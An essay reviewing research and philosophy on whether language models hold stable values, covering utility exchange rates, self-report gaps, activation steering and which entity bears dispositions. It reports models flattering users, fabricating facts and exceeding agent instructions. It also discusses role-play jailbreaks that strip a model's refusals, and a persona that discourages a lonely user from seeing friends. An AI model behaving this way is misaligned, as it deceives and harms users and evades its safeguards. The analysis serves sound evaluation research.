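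To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the utility of $N$ units of $X$. If two goods have the same $a$, then one unit of $X$ is worth

$$e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

units of $Y$. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Suppose that $a$ is 0.5. A ratio of ten to one then requires a difference of only 1.15 in utility, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A shift of 0.45 would change the ratio by a factor of 2.47, the median change that Trhlik and colleagues found between settings. Such a shift would scarcely affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes, since an asteroid strike would still come far below a kayak. A model's broad ranking can therefore be very stable while its exchange rates are not.

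The instruction to choose "A" or "B" can also affect the preferences a model expresses. GPT-4o's preference for the lives of people from some countries disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. Random forced choices would produce many cycles, so a coherent utility scale is evidence that the choices aren't random. But most of the preferences behind that scale can still be too weak, or too dependent on details, for the model to state them when it can give a neutral answer. "Depends" may also be the most sensible answer to a question about lives that leaves out all the circumstances.

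Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether utilities predict what a model says without a list of options. One question asked which painting it would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models chose the highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but utilities still fail to predict more than a third of the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and describes a gap between utility and behaviour, in which a model may rank one outcome above another without working any harder to bring it about.

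### Self-description and conduct

The same problem affects models' descriptions of their own character. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious, one pair per query. They compared the results with human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closed-source models had coherent profiles, and their nearest matches included Data, the scrupulous android in *Star Trek*.

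Prama and colleagues contrast these profiles with known failures. Models that call themselves precise make up facts, models that call themselves kind flatter their users, and models that call themselves obedient exceed their instructions when they act as agents. They also collected the traits that developers' own documents emphasise, and found obedience among the most common. A model trained to fit such a document may learn to describe itself in the document's terms whether or not it behaves that way, so self-ratings are partly a product of the training they are supposed to help evaluate.

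Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, measured the gap between self-description and behaviour more directly. They wrote 3,200 scenarios about 20 behavioural patterns, including organisation, yielding to others and financial risk. Each scenario offered two sensible ways to act, so that a model couldn't just pick the more virtuous one. Depending on the scenario, the model decided what it would do itself, advised someone on everyday life, recommended a strategy for a task or carried out a task. The researchers tested open-weight models from 2024 with 2 to 70 billion weights.

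On a scale of 100 points, questionnaire scores differed from behaviour by 22.7 points on average. The largest gap was 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset, which models often reported more than they showed. Part of the gap could come from the scales. A model that rates its love of order at 4 out of 5 gets a score of 75, but with only a moderate preference for order it could still choose an orderly arrangement over a loose one 95% of the time. That would produce a gap of 20 points even if the model had described itself accurately. It would be more informative to check whether the models that describe themselves as most orderly also make the most orderly choices.

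Liu and colleagues also tested how consistent the behaviour was across contexts. Within one kind of task, they split the scenarios in half and compared a model's profile of 20 scores in each half. The profiles correlated at 0.93, or 0.96 after a standard correction for each half having fewer scenarios. Between kinds of task, a model's profiles correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. The two kinds of advice agreed most closely, at 0.89, while first-person decisions and conduct in tasks agreed much less, at 0.63.

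These figures give a rough breakdown of the variance in a model's profile, assuming the profile consists of a part that holds in every kind of task, a part specific to one kind, and noise. The general part accounts for 76% of the variance, noise for 4% (1 − 0.96), and the specific part for the remaining 20%. Most of the difference between a model's profiles in advice and action is therefore a reproducible response to the kind of task.

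Like ipsative stability, the 76% includes whatever pattern all the models share, such as being careful with money. To isolate a model's own tendencies, one would subtract the average profile of all the models before calculating the correlations.

### Tests on internal representations

Questionnaires and scenarios measure a model's outputs. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also look for an internal state that influences many different outputs, then alter that state to see how the outputs change.

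*From Representations to Behaviors* looked for features linked to the Big Five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. For each trait, the researchers collected 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low on the trait. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active far more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 highly conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they rewrote the texts with different words and sentence structures, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature wasn't simply detecting certain words. The evidence was weaker for openness, where the difference between the two counts fell from 132 to 95 after the rewriting.

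The researchers then raised or lowered each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. They report that its choices shifted as expected in both cases and that its answers stayed coherent. On tests of social ability, the same changes improved some skills while weakening others.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of finding such directions, both using the subtraction that produces persona vectors. One used activations from the model's final responses, and the other used activations from short rationales that explained why each way of acting was attractive. Directions from responses could change the choice but often added side effects, such as a dismissive tone or a lack of effort. Directions from rationales changed the intended behaviour with fewer side effects in held-out scenarios.

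These experiments show that one internal change can alter behaviour in many situations, which would be surprising if each answer were an isolated habit. They don't show how strong the tendency is when nobody intervenes, or how often it changes. Context can also change a feature's activity, because that activity is an activation rather than a fixed weight.

Researchers could apply variance decomposition to the features themselves by recording the conscientiousness feature in many models' ordinary replies across many contexts. They would first need to match features between models. If most of the variation came from the model, the feature would measure a general tendency. If most came from the interaction between model and context, it would measure a state that particular contexts bring about. In either case, the feature reading would have to predict conduct in new contexts better than a questionnaire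 does.

### What a sound measurement would include

The choice of contexts matters most, and the number of contexts can be misleading. Return to the invented study and suppose that 0.30 of its 0.40 interaction depends on the kind of task, such as chat or coding, and only 0.10 on the particular context. With 20 contexts of a single kind, the model's general tendency accounts for

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.30+0.30/20} \approx 49\%$$

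of the ranking. Here the last term contains the 0.10 and the residual of 0.20. If the 20 contexts come from four kinds of task, the share is 77%, and it reaches 91% only if they come from 20 kinds. By this standard, thousands of variations on a survey question are worth less than a few dozen tasks that really differ. The tasks should resemble what users do, and researchers should fix the list before they see any results.

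Repeats are necessary, but two per context are enough to estimate the residual across the whole study, provided that the temperature is the one users will get. With 1,000 queries per model, asking 500 contexts twice each would give an error variance of $0.40/500 + 0.20/1000 = 0.001$ for the model's average, compared with 0.0042 for 100 contexts asked ten times each.

The questions should come in both orders and with a neutral option, and the analysis should count neutral answers as results. At least half of the test should measure what the model does, such as marking an essay or finishing a task when a lie would be easier, with self-description measured separately. Researchers should give the same test to different model families and to successive versions of one model. People could take much of it too, which would give human figures for both the interaction and the differences between individuals.

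The report on each model should give its average score, its results for each kind of task and the contexts where it did worst. A model could average 98% honesty and still lie every time it handles an expense claim.

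## Which entity the dispositions belong to

A model that is honest about everything except expense claims may value honesty, but something about those claims may stop it from being honest. Or it may only have a narrower disposition to be honest about other matters. Philosophers face the same choice with fragile glasses, but they rarely have to ask which object is fragile. With a language model, it isn't obvious which entity has the disposition, because the weights, a single conversation and a character that appears in many conversations could each have dispositions, and one could change without the others changing.

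### The basis of a disposition and what can hide it

A glass in packing material won't break when someone strikes it, yet it still seems fragile because it keeps the microstructure that makes glasses break. Philosophers call this microstructure the causal basis of the fragility, meaning the property that, together with the blow, causes a glass to break. Some think every causal basis must be a categorical property, like roundness, rather than a further fact about what the thing would do.

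The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways in which a disposition and its usual effect can fail to occur together. A mask, such as packing around a fragile glass, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. A fink changes the disposition at the moment of testing, like a device that deadens a live wire whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A mimicker produces the effect without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would still end up in pieces if struck because someone who hates the sound would tear it apart.

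Weights fit the role of a causal basis well. For a probabilistic disposition, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson require only that the basis and the stimulus together suffice for the relevant chance of the effect. A model's weights meet this requirement because, together with the context and the temperature, they fix the probability of every output. The weights also look categorical enough, since one can write them all down without mentioning anything the model would do.

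A filter outside the model masks a disposition to help if it blocks an answer that the model has written. It mimics a disposition to refuse if it blocks a request that the model would have complied with. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, mostly complied in a biological screening test with the filters off.

### When a failure is a mask

A failure that the context causes is harder to classify. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but explains it after twenty turns of playing a villain. The role may have masked the disposition to refuse or temporarily removed it, or the model may never have had a disposition that covered such conversations.

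If a model refuses harmful requests again once a suspected mask is removed, as a glass breaks easily again once its packing is removed, this shows only that the model's weights are the same as before. A model with fixed weights will return to its earlier behavior in a new conversation whatever its values are. Even a model that complies with every harmful request ending in a thank-you will refuse again once the user leaves out the thanks.

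Another approach is to describe the disposition more precisely. Some philosophers say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, rather than calling it an exception. A developer could similarly say that a model is disposed to refuse under normal conditions. This risks making the claim empty, a problem familiar from the philosophical debate. If an abnormal condition is any condition in which the glass survives, the claim means only that the glass would break except when it wouldn't. The developer therefore has to say in advance which contexts are abnormal, and give some reason other than the model's failure in them. A developer could easily justify calling a long string of nonsense abnormal, but not a thank-you.

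Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would show the effect in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. There are usually infinitely many cases, which makes proportions hard to define. Language models avoid this difficulty because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a finite number of 1,000-token contexts, $10^{5000}$. But nearly all of these are gibberish, so counting them equally would give no information about the model's values. Weighting them by actual use would make a model's values depend on its current mix of customers, and whoever chose a fixed set of weightings instead would partly decide which values the model has.

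Philosophers also disagree about whether an object's own properties can interfere with its dispositions. Packing that protects a glass is outside the glass. A jailbreak also comes from outside the model, but it works only because of how the model's own weights respond to it. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another property of its own that would destroy this microstructure if anyone struck the object. He concludes that the object isn't fragile. By the same reasoning, a model whose weights make it cooperate when given a villain prompt isn't disposed to refuse under that prompt. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* explains that Choi rejects all cases of internal interference because he sees no clear difference between those that seem absurd and those that seem plausible. The paper suggests two features of dispositions that might distinguish them.

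Allowing internal interference seems more natural for minds. We can say that someone who tells a white lie is both honest and kind, and that their kindness outweighed their honesty on this occasion. A model could likewise be disposed both to refuse and to stay in character. But if the outweighed disposition is still there, we should be able to find some other sign of it.

Research on activations offers some evidence about whether a persona masks a model's dispositions or removes them. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the default persona, the reading along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, the reading for phishing was high. If the persona had only masked the model's dislike of phishing, the reading should have stayed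 low while the model complied. The result looks more like a fink, which removes the dislike for as long as the persona lasts.

Shallower roles seem to leave more of the model's own dispositions in place. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models convincingly playing historical figures kept their internal representations of truth largely intact. In another experiment, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. Internal measurements are indirect evidence, since a direction that predicts what the current character will prefer may not be a preference itself. But they could help a tester distinguish a role that hides the disposition to refuse from one that removes it, since the output may be the same in both cases.

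### Standing states inside a conversation

The context can be part of a disposition's causal basis, as well as a trigger or a mask. *Unfinkable dispositions* notes that a causal basis is traditionally a property that the disposition depends on and that helps cause its effect, but that this property needn't be intrinsic to the object. If the weights have the disposition, the whole context is the stimulus. But if the conversation has it, then at turn thirteen the first twelve turns are part of the basis and only the new message is the stimulus.

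In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein instead suggest that a model's dispositional representations lie in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. Philosophers call a belief dispositional if a person has it even when asleep, and occurrent if it is active in her current thinking. Goldstein and Levinstein are answering an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong counter-evidence, which a model with frozen weights might seem unable to do. They reply that the model's occurrent representations do respond to evidence in the context, so it could have occurrent beliefs even if the representations in its weights don't qualify as beliefs.

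This division accounts for the dispositions a model brings to every conversation, but not for those that arise during one. Suppose a user says her name is Anna and then spends an hour asking about spreadsheets. Throughout that hour, the model would give her name if asked. That is a standing disposition, like a sleeping person's belief, but it isn't in the weights. It depends on the transcript and on the activations the server has stored from it. A conversation that drifts may build up similar standing dispositions, such as a tendency to dismiss the user's family.

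If beliefs can belong to individual conversations, a model that contradicts itself between two conversations isn't necessarily lying in either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so what looks like deception may be better understood as honest. They compare the problem with judging animals. A dog that whines to go out and then plays may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One can investigate by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. This test works because the dog's beliefs stay much the same between trials. Each trial with a model is a new context, which may change the belief the tester is trying to measure.

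### The model, the instance and the thread

Chalmers asks what users are talking to, without first deciding whether it has a mind. He uses the term quasi-belief, and Congdon (2025) quotes his definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can suitably be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the apartment. But the concept lets us ask whose quasi-values are stable before settling what a mind is.

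According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers thinks the entity we talk to should meet five conditions. It should process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, appear to have coherent beliefs and desires, really have the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, and be a single unified system.

Chalmers gives three reasons against choosing the model as the thing we talk to. A model is an abstract function, which could exist without running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to seems to. And it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. The first reason is the easiest to answer, because we could choose the model as it runs on some hardware. The second is more interesting here, because the case for exceptional stability starts from the same fact. If Chalmers is right, the fixed weights are stable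 partly because they aren't the thing that takes part in the conversation. The third depends on how much a model's behavior varies in practice, and it would be weaker if the model's broad priorities held in most contexts.

A particular piece of hardware is no better, because one server handles many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from New York, Texas and California. The virtual instance avoids this problem because it is the model running on one conversation, wherever the computation happens. But it is a poor fit when a service switches models mid-conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, which can survive such a switch. A thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversational history of the one before.

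Beckmann and Butlin think that too little carries over when the model changes. The new model can't use the old one's stored keys and values, so it has to read the transcript and compute its own. Their example is a line of verse that Claude wrote to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it steered the words toward "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and it might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. By contrast, when the same model moves to another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same internal states.

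Congdon argues that even an instance may be too large a unit. Some models send different tokens through different sets of weights. One could also, in principle, alternate between two companies' models token by token and still get coherent text, though he hasn't tried it. He would therefore recognise threads, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. Beckmann and Butlin point out that when a single model sends tokens through different weights, all the tokens still share the same attention layers, so the connections between them remain. Alternating between two models is a better objection to the thread, since the text could stay coherent while no internal state passed between them.

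Congdon also doubts that quasi-beliefs are useful if one prompt can reverse them. An instruction to play a villain, or to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, seems to replace the interlocutor at once. He accepts that a few preferences persist more widely, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models, and they suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a different agent, so the agent in a chess session wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. This is close to the instance view. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied behaviour, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe to achieve that goal. The model would then be more stable than it looks, but its stable disposition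 would be to flatter. This hypothesis needs a definition of pleasing that excludes some answers, because otherwise any answer in any setting could count as what the user wanted.

### Birch's objection

All these proposals except Congdon's assume that something lasts from one step of a conversation to the next. Jonathan Birch denies this and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. People arguably persist because their memories, beliefs and character continue from one moment to the next. He argues that successive steps in a language model share only a transcript and the same abstract weights, and that this connection is too weak for a conversational partner to persist.

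Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries rich internal states forward, including states that resemble beliefs and intentions. The rabbit plan, for example, was guiding the output halfway through the line, before the word appeared in the transcript. Birch could answer that a server can rebuild all these states from the transcript. That makes the connection indirect, but it doesn't make it thin, because the rebuilt states guide the next words as the originals would have.

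In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin tested whether these stored states matter. They took a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious and, without changing the text, shifted the stored keys and values for the model's own replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in 16 of its layers. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original states and a "language model" in all ten with the shifted states. On 12 other questions, the shift lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (the conscious character).

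The later replies therefore depended on stored states as well as on the words. The experiment is preliminary, covering one model in one conversation. If Birch is nevertheless right, nothing lasts long enough during a conversation to have stable or unstable values, which leaves only the function from context to output to assess.

### Personas as bearers

Chalmers often hears from people who believe that a new entity, which he calls "Aura", has emerged in their conversations with a chatbot. A conversation that starts with the default persona and ends with Aura uses the same weights and one continuous transcript, but the apparent values change. Beckmann and Butlin propose two views on which the persona helps determine which entity is present.

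On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so this conversation contains two minds, one after the other. An obvious objection is based on the case of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. We usually think that Gage survived with a different character, although his acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage". Beckmann and Butlin answer that bodily continuity matters in his case, whereas a conversation has no body. They find it harder to answer the point that Gage kept his memories, because Aura also has access to everything the assistant said and computed.

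The persona may also be active only while the model writes. In a second small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen near the default persona during its own replies. Qwen's readings on the user's messages hardly differed from those in the uncontrolled conversation, which suggests that the network may use the same direction to represent the user. If so, a persona-mind would exist only intermittently, unless being ready to resume is enough for it to continue existing.

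On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce behaviour when a given persona is active. The same persona, Aura, can then appear in thousands of conversations. If a user loses her account and later gets the same model to produce the same character, it seems natural to say that she has partly recovered the Aura she knew, though no memory connects the two conversations. Two simultaneous appearances of Aura could also hold contradictory beliefs if their users had told them different things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times.

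The model-persona view needs personas with boundaries, so that we can tell when the same persona has returned. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that persona space contains regions that models tend to enter and resist leaving. Their best evidence is that fine-tuning on quite different narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and extreme sports, moved models in similar "evil" directions. The evidence for an Aura region is weaker. Lu and colleagues could largely predict a model's position on the Assistant Axis from the latest user message, which fits a model that follows its user at least as well as it fits one that is stuck in a region. If training ever left only one persona accessible, the model-persona view would give each model a single mind and become a version of the model view.

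A character could also be real without any such region. Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if recognising it lets someone describe or predict things more efficiently. Aura would then exist as long as treating the replies as hers predicted them better than the alternatives, whatever hardware or weights produced them. This fits how users experience the conversation, but it makes identity depend on how someone describes the replies, so one reader may see two characters where another sees a single character who changes.

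### One conversation, four counts

Suppose a lonely user has a conversation of 20 replies with a model. In the first 12, the default persona is active, and the probability that it would encourage him to see his friends if the subject came up is 95%. In the last 8, Aura is active and the probability is 10%.

| Bearer | What the conversation contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two contexts for one unchanged function | No change, but strong dependence on context |
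| Virtual instance | One individual whose rate fell from 95% to 10% | Very unstable |
| Persona within the instance | Two individuals, steady at 95% and 10% | Both stable, but short-lived |
| Persona across instances | Appearances of two individuals found in other conversations too | Both stable and long-lived |

Here, the verdict is the same for the thread and the virtual instance because only one model took part. If the change had occurred because the service switched models after reply 12, the thread would be very unstable, but each of its two instances would be stable.

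The persona views achieve their stability partly by definition. If the rate instead fell steadily by 5 points per reply, from 95% to 10% over 18 replies, a single individual would change by 85 points. If we divided the conversation into two individuals of nine replies, each would change by 40 points. Six individuals of three replies would each change by 10 points, and 18 individuals of one reply would not change at all. Natural boundaries between personas would limit how finely we could divide the conversation, which is another reason the evidence for them matters. Without such boundaries, calling personas stable means little unless we also state how long they last. Chalmers describes a similar trade-off, in which personas are less persistent than instances but more psychologically unified.

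The choice of entity also affects who seems to be at fault. If Aura discourages the user from seeing his friends, the developer could say the assistant's values never changed. This is true on the instance-persona view, but the developer released weights that can produce both characters, and the user had no warning when one replaced the other.

Comparisons between models and people need to use the same rule for when a change of character counts as a replacement. We count Gage before and after the accident as one man whose character changed. If a change of persona counts as a replacement, we should also count Gage as two men, each with a fairly steady character, and human values will look more stable too. Counting one changed Gage but two unchanged personas makes the model look more stable than the man only because the rule is different.
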